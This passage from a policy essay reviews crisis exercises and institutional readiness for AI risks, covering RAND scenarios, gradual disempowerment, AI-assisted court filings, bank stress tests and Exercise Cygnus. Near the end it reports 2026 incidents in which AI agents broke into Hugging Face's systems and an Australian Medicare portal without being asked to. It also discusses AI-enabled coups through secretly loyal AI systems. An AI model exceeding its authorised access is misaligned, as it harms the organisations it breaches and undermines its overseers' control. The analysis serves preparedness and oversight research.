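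In the second turn, the groups' ideas for fighting the AI ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. All four groups also wanted to close a coordination gap by setting up a private channel to the Chinese government before any such crisis.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which no attack has occurred. US intelligence first reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a project to achieve AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims that its own system has reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

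Participants were told about both projects but had to decide whether to believe either claim. The company had a reason to exaggerate because it was asking for help, and China's target might have been unrealistic. Predd and colleagues conclude from the exercise that the government needs more capacity to understand frontier AI at home and abroad, as well as a framework for dealing with the companies that develop it.

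The participants also disagreed about how much time they had, depending on what they understood AGI to be. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. People who expect rivals to catch up soon have less reason to hurry.

Suppose an independent check of the company's claim would take eight weeks. After reading the same briefing, an official who thinks the race could be over in six weeks will want to act without the check, while one who expects the effects to unfold over several years will want to wait for it. Whether the government has a time gap therefore depends partly on what its officials believe about AGI. A desk analyst who sets the pace of events in advance, as in the earlier calculation about the Kill Switch Act's 15-day reporting period,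 would not discover this disagreement.

It also gives anyone who wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to claim that time is short. A government that lacks the expertise to check whether a company has built AGI can't easily check whether it must respond this month either. It could accept a false claim of urgency and skip the procedures that might have exposed it. Predd and colleagues' finding is therefore a poor argument for simply making the procedures faster. Some may only cause delay, but others let lawyers check that an order is legal or let Congress control spending. Before the crisis, officials could decide which steps they may postpone, for how long, and who will review the decision afterwards.

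Participants who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow its progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Proposals for helping American companies included investment, looser energy regulation and access to proprietary or even classified data. Participants who expected a large first-mover advantage took these measures more seriously, even where the measures might destabilise relations with China.

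### Viral Uplift and action outside government

Viral Uplift has more published evidence behind it than the other two scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, including senior officials, analysts and subject specialists. In the scenario, the accidental release of an AI-generated virus has caused a pandemic, and several states and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons.

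Participants debated whether AI makes existing biological threats worse or changes their nature, and whether governments should restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. They also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. They considered better biological surveillance and early warning the most important capability, so the main gap was in knowledge. Surveillance would also help against a natural outbreak.

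Surveillance may have received high priority partly because the story begins when the virus is already spreading, and restricting the model that generated it would not stop the pandemic. Wasil and colleagues, who considered an earlier stage of a similar threat, prioritized prevention. Comparing the two approaches fairly would require a version of Viral Uplift in which participants meet before anyone has made the virus.

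A government may also depend on people who do not attend National Security Council meetings. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) used five RAND exercises, interviews and earlier research to study what businesses and civil society could do. They argue that governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks of transformative AI in time, because private companies do most of the development and many of the effects appear outside direct state control. This is mainly a means gap, since the state depends on other people's staff and equipment.

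Cibralic and colleagues suggest that AI developers and cloud providers keep dedicated risk teams with formal ways to report problems to senior managers. A smaller company could start by listing its uses of AI and making sure a person can override the important ones. Large customers, investors and insurers could reward safer developers. Employers, unions and community organisations could prepare for job losses and give people credible information.

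These measures could start under existing law, but most of them would not give anyone the authority of a governance institution. For example, an insurer can refuse to cover a reckless developer, but it can't order an uninsured developer to stop. Cibralic and colleagues combined the exercises with other evidence, so it is hard to tell how much the exercises contributed to these proposals.

### European and Canadian findings

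The American exercises might reveal problems peculiar to the United States, so exercises held elsewhere are a useful comparison. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from RAND's European branch, describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, helped develop the sessions. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

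Their crisis involved FlowGPT, an imaginary AI model that the government had publicly backed and funded. Criminals were using it to carry out many cyber attacks. Ministers could pressure its developer, but this meant admitting a policy failure and harming a company they regarded as a strategic asset. In the second turn, a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and that anyone could download, so restricting FlowGPT would no longer stop the attacks.

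Participants had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, and they spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding. This time gap had little to do with the speed of any agency. Governments also relied on the developer's own account of the model's risks and had no baseline assessment of how exposed their critical infrastructure was. Shamir and colleagues suggest that governments could use public funding and procurement as leverage to get more information. FlowGPT's government had already paid for the model, so it could have asked for this information when it signed the contract.

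The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the Canadian prime minister and cabinet, held a full-day workshop in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what they heard but not reveal who said it. Cass-Beggs and da Mota summarise the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*.

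Participants considered five possible worlds in 2030. In one, AI has stalled, and in another, it is advanced and mostly controllable but creates new vulnerabilities across society. The other three feature artificial superintelligence, which greatly exceeds human abilities: several controllable systems compete, one controllable system dominates, or nobody can control the systems. Participants discussed these worlds and possible policies instead of playing ministers in an emergency, so the workshop provides little evidence about how officials decide under pressure.

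Its main recommendation was that governments prepare for the full range of scenarios, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also proposed preventing anyone in the world from developing AGI until a legitimate and qualified process had found the risk tolerable. No existing institution could enforce such a rule worldwide, so the proposal points to a gap in authority. It is less clear whether the proposal originated in the discussion, because Cass-Beggs and da Mota also drew their key messages from earlier literature, and participants had received a background paper describing the scenarios.

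Participants in all these countries raised the need for international arrangements to be in place before a crisis. The Europeans found negotiations too slow once the crisis had begun, and the Americans wanted a channel to China. Participants in the Canadian workshop concluded that avoiding the worst risks would probably require cooperation among all governments with jurisdiction over the leading AI companies. Both the American and European participants also couldn't judge AI systems without relying on the companies that made them, and didn't know which infrastructure to protect first.

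These agreements are less independent than they look, because the American and European exercises share a method and the two cyber scenarios raise similar problems. The AI Security Institute, which helped develop the European sessions, evaluates models, so its staff may be especially alert to the lack of independent evaluation elsewhere. But reliance on developers also came up in Two Moonshots, which has no cyber attack, so that finding is more persuasive than one that came up in only one scenario.

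### From a possible failure to a frequent one

A single exercise can show that a failure is possible. If experienced officials spend much of a session arguing about whether they face a crisis, real ministers could do the same. But exercise reports mix participants' behaviour with their opinions. In the European exercise, participants did argue about thresholds during the session. Participants in Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could shut down vulnerable systems, but this was an informed opinion, and nobody tried to shut any down. To confirm that the government lacks this ability, an analyst would have to examine the relevant laws and ask the companies that operate the systems.

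An exercise can't show how often a failure would occur. RAND's exercises start with a crisis, so they don't show how likely a crisis is or how often early warnings would have led officials to prevent it. They also don't test whether a decision would have worked, because RAND writes both turns in advance. A group that gives excellent advice in the first turn of Robot Insurgency still finds AI agents spreading around the world a week later. The European officials lost much of their leverage in the second turn because the designers had planned it. The session ends with a recommendation, before a court, Congress or an electricity company could obstruct it.

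The participants are also a selected group. Current and former government officials filled 17 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency runs, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. In the third run, nine of the 12 participants were junior analysts and none had served as a senior decision-maker. RAND looked for officials whose agencies dealt with AI or national security, then added people who had shown an interest in AI or whom others recommended. People chosen this way may find an AI crisis more credible than a typical cabinet would. RAND names the departments that supplied current officials, and Homeland Security, which would issue the orders under the Kill Switch Act, isn't among them.

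The organisers can influence the results even if they try to be neutral. The facilitator decides which remarks to pursue, and the options from the imaginary staffs make some responses easier to consider. Notetakers record the capabilities that participants request and those the discussion only implies. RAND analysts then choose the key issues from the notes, so some of the needs in the reports are the analysts' own inferences.

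A two-hour exercise without preparation also differs from a real crisis, and it isn't obvious which way this distorts the result. Real department heads would have lawyers, specialists and probably more time. They would also be tired and afraid of the political consequences, and they might distrust one another more than volunteers do.

Repeating an exercise can reveal more possible failures. If one group in four would notice a particular problem, such as compromised communications, the chance of missing it is 75 per cent with one run, 32 per cent with four and about 6 per cent with ten. Repetition also shows which disagreements persist when different people take part.

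Crisis exercises are much weaker evidence of how often groups would behave a certain way. If all four groups in a set of runs behave the same way, the result is still compatible, at the usual 95 per cent level, with only 47 per cent of such groups behaving that way. Ten out of ten would raise the figure to 74 per cent. Both figures assume that RAND drew the groups at random from everyone who might have to make the decision, but RAND doesn't choose participants at random. Viral Uplift's 119 participants count as about ten observations for this purpose, because people in the same room influence one another.

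The published exercises also lack a control group, meaning a comparable group that faces the same crisis with one thing changed. When participants say that faster attribution would have helped, there is no group that had it to compare them with. RAND made small changes to Robot Insurgency between its four runs to sharpen the discussion, but these make the runs slightly harder to compare.

Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenario with changes that could provide such a comparison. In some runs, participants may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. RAND could randomly assign groups to the old and new versions, keep everything else the same, and have people who don't know which version a group played assess its decisions. If groups that immediately learned who was responsible still disagreed about whether to cooperate with China, faster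 attribution alone would not fix the response.

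## Institutions that keep running but lose what they depend on

RAND's exercises begin with an event that ministers can't ignore, such as an attack or a pandemic, but an institution can also fail without any event that would give a security council a reason to meet. A tax office can send every bill on time while the wages it taxes shrink, and a court can follow its rules exactly while lawsuits become so easy to write that it receives more than its judges can read.

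The British Transformation Economy scenario is useful for studying such failures because its AI systems mostly do what their operators want. GO-Science assumes that firms automate many remote jobs from 2029 and that only half of the displaced workers find new work. People still approve the big strategic decisions, but they override AI less and less.

### The dependence test

A dependence test examines what an institution needs from people instead of what the law empowers it to do. It has four steps:

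1. List what the institution relies on, including things no statute mentions. Examples are taxed wages, officials who can refuse orders, voters with economic weight, and costs that limit the number of claims.
2. For each item, record what it supplies and what hold it gives people over the institution. Wages supply revenue, for instance, and they give workers a hold because the government loses money if they strike or emigrate.
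3. Ask what the scenario does to each item.
4. If the scenario removes something, look for a substitute and check whether it restores the hold as well as the supply.

The distinction between supply and hold follows an argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025). People influence states and economies explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because neither can run without human work. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

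An institution can appear fully repaired when a substitute has restored only its output. An AI system might process benefit claims faster than the clerks it replaces, but the clerks could also have refused to apply an unlawful rule or told a journalist about it.

### Taxing wages that no longer exist

In the Transformation Economy, revenue from taxes on wages falls while welfare spending rises. In an invented example, a government raises 100 units of revenue, of which 60 come from taxes on wages, 10 from taxes on profits and 30 from other sources, such as sales taxes. If the wage bill falls by 30 per cent and the tax on it falls in proportion, the government loses 18 per cent of its revenue before any offset.

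Suppose the government taxes wages at an average of 30 per cent and profits at 25 per cent. The wage bill is 200 units and profits are 40 units before automation saves employers 60 units in wages. To make up the 18 units of lost wage tax from profits alone, taxes on profits would have to yield 28 units instead of 10. The rate this requires depends on where the saved wages go.

| Share of saved wages that becomes profit taxable at home | Taxable profits | Tax rate needed to raise 28 units |
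|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 28% |
| Half | 70 | 40% |
| None | 40 | 70% |

If all the savings stay in the country as profit, a small increase in the tax rate is enough. But a British firm that replaces staff with AI pays some of the saved wages to its AI supplier, which reduces the firm's own taxable profit. In the scenario, two American companies supply most of the AI, and Britain also relies on cloud computing elsewhere in Europe. Much of the profit therefore arises abroad, where the British government can't easily tax it, and the same automation could damage the British budget while improving the American one.

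Other changes would widen the gap. If welfare spending rose by 6 units, the rate in the middle row would have to be about 49 per cent. Sales taxes might not help, because GO-Science expects lower consumer demand to cancel almost all the growth that advanced AI would otherwise bring.

States already tax capital, however, and they can also tax land or the sale of AI services, wherever the supplier reports its profits. The scenario includes no British policy response, so it shows the pressure on the budget but not how a competent Treasury would respond. This objection is strong for a country that hosts the leading AI companies but weaker for Britain. Britain's access to the best systems may depend on its relations with the United States, and taxing American suppliers could put that access at risk.

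Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI would still generate tax revenue. They worry that a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less need for productive citizens, even if its budget balanced. They compare it to a rentier state, which relies on income such as oil revenue and can use that money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A better tax on profits could replace the lost revenue without restoring the influence that taxpayers once had over the government.

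### People who can refuse

A coup needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, and civil servants have to keep the government working for its new rulers. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out that even dictators rely on others today, but argue that AI could do the work of these people and so remove their ability to block a coup by refusing to take part.

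Forethought's report "AI-Enabled Coups" identifies heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects as the most likely plotters, and argues that even an established democracy could be at risk. Its summary gives three reasons for concern. Institutional leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone. Somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

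In Wiblin's interview *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), Davidson describes three routes to power. Plotters could subvert the existing armed forces, they could build their own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. A crisis exercise is least likely to detect the third route, because the leader could act through a series of orders that each look routine.

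Replacing many officials with copies of one model also makes refusal less likely, even if the model is as principled as the officials were. Suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has a 30 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 97 per cent. If ten copies of one model replace them and all respond alike, the chance falls to 30 per cent. With models from three independent suppliers, it would be 66 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and one refusal may not stop a coup, so the example overstates the protection officials provide. But it shows why Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

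AI could also strengthen oversight. Inspectors could use it to examine every order an agency issues, and a system trained to refuse illegal orders might do so more reliably than a frightened officer. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties and shared access to the most advanced systems. Whether oversight becomes stronger depends largely on who controls the AI used for it. A legislature may be able to check more than it can now if its model is as good as the executive's, but if it depends on the executive for its model, it may see only what the executive chooses to show.

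The scenario also has to assume the AI capabilities that the argument depends on. Davidson and colleagues write about AI that surpasses top experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber offence, but in the Transformation Economy, AI only matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. Robots are also uncommon outside industry, so plotters would still need soldiers. They might not need as many civil servants, because software can stop a grant or delete names from a register without a robot. There has been no AI-enabled coup to check this against, so the argument depends on how ordinary coups work and on what future systems may be able to do.

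### Courts when filing is cheap

Courts and public agencies rely on the effort needed to make a claim, because it limits how many they receive. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models suing without a lawyer as worthwhile only if the value of the claim, multiplied by the chance of winning, exceeds the cost of drafting it.

A hypothetical legal claim that would pay $10,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of success is worth $1,000 on average, so a person who would need $1,500 worth of time to draft it would not sue. If AI reduces the drafting cost to $500, suing becomes worthwhile, even after the $405 fee for filing in an American federal court.

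Records from those courts suggest that something like this is happening. Among cases not brought by prisoners, the share with a self-represented party stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent for nearly two decades, but reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 districts to exclude local changes that affected both groups. Relative to the petitions, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points since 2022, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Part of this difference comes from a fall in self-representation among prisoners.

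The increase was largest in several kinds of case that require a lot of drafting. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 per cent before 2023 to 38 per cent in 2025, while the share in intellectual property cases hardly changed. Small-claims filings in California, which need only a one-page form, did not rise. Zhang and colleagues work for an AI company, but their court figures come from official records.

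This evidence doesn't prove that AI caused the increase. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts points to rising consumer debt and notes that self-represented filings also grew by nearly 13 per cent between 2007 and 2013, a period that included the Great Recession. Debt may well contribute, but Zhang and colleagues count a much faster rise of 86 per cent in three years.

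The complaints provide more direct evidence. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal complaints. It flagged 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. The detector produced one false positive in 800 complaints from the years before AI tools were widespread.

The work for courts has grown faster than the number of cases. Shah and Levy counted the docket entries, which record filings, orders and other events, from the first 180 days of each case. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases generated 158 per cent more entries per court than before, and the average number per case had risen from 16.9 to 23.3. But the cases did not take longer to resolve. The courts may have absorbed the extra work, or judges may be giving each case less attention, and the time taken to resolve a case can't show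 which.

The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* temporarily closed to submissions in 2023, when AI-written stories helped push the number it received to five times the usual level. Federal courts can't respond to a similar surge by closing to new cases, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

Using AI to draft complaints doesn't seem to have helped the new litigants win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of complaints with signs of AI drafting, compared with 53.6 per cent of similar complaints without them. The people who filed the apparently AI-drafted complaints won no more often, but they were more likely to be first-time litigants. They may have had weaker cases, so the higher dismissal rate doesn't show that AI harmed their chances.

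High costs used to keep out some good claims from people who couldn't afford a lawyer. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that federal judges have called the surge in AI-assisted filings by people without lawyers an "existential threat" while acknowledging that AI could improve access to justice. If a court restored the old costs, for example by raising its fees, it would protect itself partly by keeping those people out again.

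Agencies report similar pressure. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, 54 per cent more than the year before. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), this was partly because AI tools suggested the ombudsman to people seeking help. Inquiries rose by only 19 per cent, to 492, so there were about 14 for every 100 complaints, down from about 18. More complaints may have fallen outside the office's remit, or the office may have become more selective because it was busy. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, up 23 per cent. It told Capital Brief that AI-generated complaints sometimes rely on irrelevant law.

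In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) oversees the public's right to request information from public bodies. The ICO's *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests* (2026) reports that such requests are becoming more numerous and complex. The guidance is meant to restore the lost filter without excluding everyone who uses AI. It suggests advice for public bodies to give requesters and lists signs that a request may be vexatious, such as using AI solely to disrupt an authority's work.

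The share of complaints that the UK Information Commissioner's Office handled within six months fell from 98 per cent in 2024/25 to 69 per cent in 2025/26, as Local Government Lawyer reported. These figures do not separate the effect of AI from other causes.

Courts and agencies could use AI to read the filings that AI helps people write. If filings surge enough, this may be the only affordable way to handle them, but it should also be tested for whether it removes something these institutions depend on. If software decides which claims a judge sees, for example, claimants may no longer be sure that a person will consider their case. A right to human review would restore that assurance only if enough judges had time to carry out the reviews.

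### Voters without economic weight

Most working-age adults matter to a democratic government both as voters and as workers who fund and staff it. In Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the work disappears but elections continue. A government that ignores the result then has less to lose, because it no longer needs those citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices or serve in its army. Surveillance and automated policing could also make protest less effective.

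The usual remedies may not work because the economy, the state and culture affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. If the state then supports displaced workers from taxes on AI, it gains economic power over them, and they lose the economic power they had over it. This can happen without any company or country intending it, because each may hand decisions to AI for fear of falling behind competitors that do. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

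History gives some reasons to doubt this bleak conclusion. Institutions survived the shift of economic power from landowners to industrialists, and many later gave political rights to industrial workers. Pensioners produce little of what the economy sells, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that income of this kind does less damage where strong institutions already exist. Near-term scenarios have the same advantage because they begin with today's democracies.

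Industrial workers won their rights partly because they could strike and because states needed them as soldiers. People displaced by AI would have less of that kind of power. Pensioners show that votes can protect a group without much economic weight, but they live in countries where most other adults work. No democracy has tested whether votes would still protect such a group if it included most adults.

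*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Voters might interrupt it. In the Transformation Economy, AI is the decisive political issue by 2030 and has drawn large protests, while most people still have jobs and everyone still has a vote. Analysts should therefore run the dependence test in stages and ask at each one whether people still have enough power to change course. If AI spreads slowly, people will have longer to act, but they could still lose that power, because Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump.

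### Evidence of adaptation or erosion

An institution adapts if people who lose one way to influence it gain another that works. It erodes if it keeps producing decisions, payments or judgments while fewer people can stop or change them. Ordinary performance figures can look good in both cases, so an analyst needs other evidence to tell them apart.

| Institution | Figure that may look healthy | Evidence of adaptation | Evidence of erosion |
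|---|---|---|---|
| Public finance | Total revenue | The legislature can raise taxes on AI profits against the companies' wishes | A few companies supply much of the revenue and negotiate their own rates |
| Civil service and army | Orders completed on time | Officials or independent AI systems block unlawful orders | Officials approve almost everything, including obvious errors |
| Courts and agencies | Cases closed | Sound claims succeed as often and as quickly as before | Judges spend less time on each case and make more mistakes |
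| Elections | Turnout | Policy follows the vote even when AI owners object | Governments change but policies on AI do not |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring labour's share of national income, AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. These figures would measure how quickly people are becoming less necessary, but not whether they have gained another source of influence, so a low labour share is compatible with either adaptation or erosion.

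A more direct method is to test whether officials still reject bad recommendations from an AI system. If they override only 2 per cent of its recommendations, the system may be excellent, or the officials may have stopped checking. An inspector could plant 100 clearly unlawful recommendations among the real ones and repeat the test two years later. If officials caught 80 the first time and 20 the second, their oversight would have weakened, even if the system's real recommendations had improved.

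Such comparisons need a baseline from before the change. The federal courts have about two decades of filing records, so researchers could recognise the surge in self-representation quickly. Governments keep no comparable record of how often officials refuse improper orders, and they would have to start one while officials still do most of the government's work.

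## How predicted gaps compare with real events

An inspector can plant unlawful recommendations to see whether officials still catch them, but nobody can start a pandemic or let a dangerous model escape as a test. Gaps in preparation for such events often stay hidden until one happens, and finding them beforehand helps only if somebody then closes them. Banking and public health have longer records than AI of whether people found gaps beforehand and whether they then closed them.

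### The American bank tests of 2009

In late February 2009, during a financial crisis, American supervisors began testing the country's 19 largest bank holding companies. These firms held two-thirds of the banking system's assets, according to Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke (2009, *Statement by Chairman Ben S. Bernanke*). Supervisors tested all 19 against the same two scenarios for 2009 and 2010, one close to what forecasters expected and the other a deeper recession. They wanted to know how much capital each firm needed to survive the deeper recession and keep lending.

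Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before they reach depositors. To pass, a firm had to finish 2010 with common equity, the part that shareholders lose first, worth at least 4 per cent of its assets after weighting them for risk. A broader measure of capital had to reach 6 per cent. A firm that fell short had to raise the difference. For example, a firm with $100 billion of weighted assets and $3 billion of common equity at the end of the scenario would have to raise another $1 billion.

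Supervisors projected losses of up to $599 billion and told ten of the 19 firms to raise a total of about $75 billion, according to press reports collected by the blog beSpacific. The ten had a month to produce a plan and six months to carry it out, and the Treasury was ready to supply whatever private investors would not. Nine raised enough, but the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, needed more public money.

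The scenario was an inaccurate forecast. Average unemployment in 2009 was 9.3 per cent, higher than the 8.9 per cent assumed for the deeper recession. The test still identified firms with too little capital, and regulators made them raise more.

Economists disagree about how much the test helped end the panic. Bank shares had begun to recover in March, two months before the results, and the Treasury's promise may have reassured investors more than the test did. The Wall Street Journal reported that some banks had bargained their shortfalls down. In a 2010 study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out which firms would fall short but not by how much. This suggests that investors learned something new from the published results, though less than the supervisors' admirers sometimes claim.

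A stress test can have a common scenario and a pass mark and still miss serious weaknesses. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010, failed seven and found a total shortfall of only €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, but four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. The scenario had been too mild, so passing gave false reassurance.

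### Exercise Cygnus

British planners had ranked pandemic influenza first among national risks for years when they ran Exercise Cygnus in October 2016. More than 950 people from central government, the health service, local authorities and other bodies took part over three days. The exercise began in the seventh week of a fictional influenza pandemic that could infect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths.

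The organisers concluded that Britain's plans and capabilities could not cope with a severe pandemic. They identified 22 detailed lessons, including the need to expand social care quickly and to manage a very large number of deaths. The gaps proved real in 2020, when, for example, care homes struggled to protect residents while hospitals discharged patients into them.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had concentrated on coping with the disease rather than preventing its spread. Cygnus reinforced this focus on coping. Because the virus was already widespread when the exercise began, participants did not have to decide whether to close the borders, trace contacts, build a mass testing system or order a lockdown. RAND's Viral Uplift exercise has a similar limitation.

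The government had a chance to notice the omission. Earlier in 2016, health officials ran a smaller exercise called Alice about an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and supplies of protective equipment. But when COVID-19 arrived, the national strategy was still the 2011 plan for influenza, and Hallett found that ministers and officials virtually abandoned it.

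According to evidence given to the inquiry, the government had completed only eight of the 22 lessons from Cygnus by June 2020. A board set up to improve readiness had gone about a year without meeting while officials prepared for a possible no-deal exit from the European Union. After Cygnus, officials did draft emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Closing that gap in authority required lawyers to draft legislation, whereas expanding social care would have required money and staff every year.

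### From a finding to a repair

The American test gave each firm a sum to raise, a deadline, and an alternative if it missed the deadline. Cygnus produced a list of lessons for several departments, with no pass mark and no penalty for failing to act on a lesson. American supervisors also published each bank's result, so investors could press the weak ones. The British government did not publish the Cygnus report until October 2020, so few outsiders knew what to press for in the years when pressure might have helped.

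The supervisors had other advantages. They were testing private companies they had the power to command, and the crisis had already frightened everyone involved. The British government was testing itself in a calm year, and no outside body could compel it to act. A parliament or an independent auditor could partly fill that role. Hallett recommended a new independent statutory body for preparedness and national pandemic exercises at least every three years, with findings published within three months and an action plan within six.

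Two cases can't show which of these features mattered most. The Irish bank case suggests that strict follow-up helps little if the scenario is too easy, and Cygnus suggests that a demanding scenario helps little without follow-up.

### Two unplanned tests in 2026

The AI incidents of 2026 were unplanned tests of institutions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In June, another OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate data on Australian health spending. The agent was researching public spending on medicines for an internal OpenAI test, and nobody had asked it to get round the website's restrictions.

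The table uses OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach and press coverage of it. It also uses the dates in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of government emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November.

| Event | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 11 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Affected body finds out | By 16 July, from its own monitoring | 11 September, from OpenAI's email |
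| OpenAI identifies its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Notice to government | 16 July, through a public statement | 10 September, by email |
| Official action | US Senate inquiry, by 11 September | Portal taken offline, 15 September |
| Onset to OpenAI's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Onset to notice | 5 days | 83 days |
| Onset to official action | Up to 62 days | 88 days |

The Hugging Face column is a generous reading, because the public statement of 16 July disclosed an attack but not who was behind it. Officials could not have learned that from OpenAI before 20 July.

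The usual figure for the Australian delay is 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the public disclosure.

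### Where the 88 days went

The Medicare dates show who was responsible for each part of the 88-day delay. For up to 54 days (61 per cent), apparently nobody knew that the agent had broken in. For at least 29 days (33 per cent), OpenAI knew but did not tell Australia. The government then took about five days (6 per cent) to find the email, confirm the problem and take the portal offline.

The longest period reflects a knowledge gap. OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review of billions of past test and training runs, which it began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, it might have found the incident later or not at all. The Australian authorities had not noticed it, and the government asked its inquiry to find out why, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

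ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a mistaken alarm wastes an agency's time, but a company can send a provisional warning on the first day and correct it later. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. This is an authority gap, because no official could have required the warning.

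The email arrived at 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September, in a public inbox for reporting security problems. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked the inbox once a day and found the email almost 36 hours later. Its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September. That afternoon they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and they took the portal offline at six.

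Wasil and colleagues warned of a very similar failure in 2024, and the hotline they proposed for the United States would have suited Australia too. Mengesha and colleagues make the related point that reporting laws assume the recipient of a report can work out who is responsible, contain the problem and repair the damage.

Information moved slowly inside the government as well. Nine days passed after the email before anyone told the prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator or the country's AI Safety Institute. A minister's adviser had to ask whether anyone had told the institute, noting that "we will get asked when they were advised". Services Australia had sensibly concentrated on securing the system, but it treated the event as an ordinary computer fault even though the AI's behaviour was what made it unusual.

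The agency also rated the incident's impact "low", which was fair given the harm done. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held no personal Medicare records and that the agent's visits to three other official websites appeared entirely normal. But a scale based only on harm gives an agency no reason to respond quickly when an AI does something serious that nobody asked for and happens to cause little damage. The ministers in RAND's European exercises had a similar problem because they had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis.

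Even after they had the email, Australian officials depended on OpenAI to understand it. They weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until they had a technical briefing with the company on 22 September, 12 days after the notice. This matches the reliance on developers that came up in both the American and European exercises.

An ordinary audit had also found weaknesses at Services Australia. In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) judged the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only partly effective and found it poorly prepared to keep services running after a major breach, according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations. In the same audit, the ANAO reported that 82 per cent of the federal bodies covered by a self-assessment said they had an incident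 response plan. An agency can have such a plan and still leave the inbox that should trigger it unread for a day and a half.

### What the law requires now

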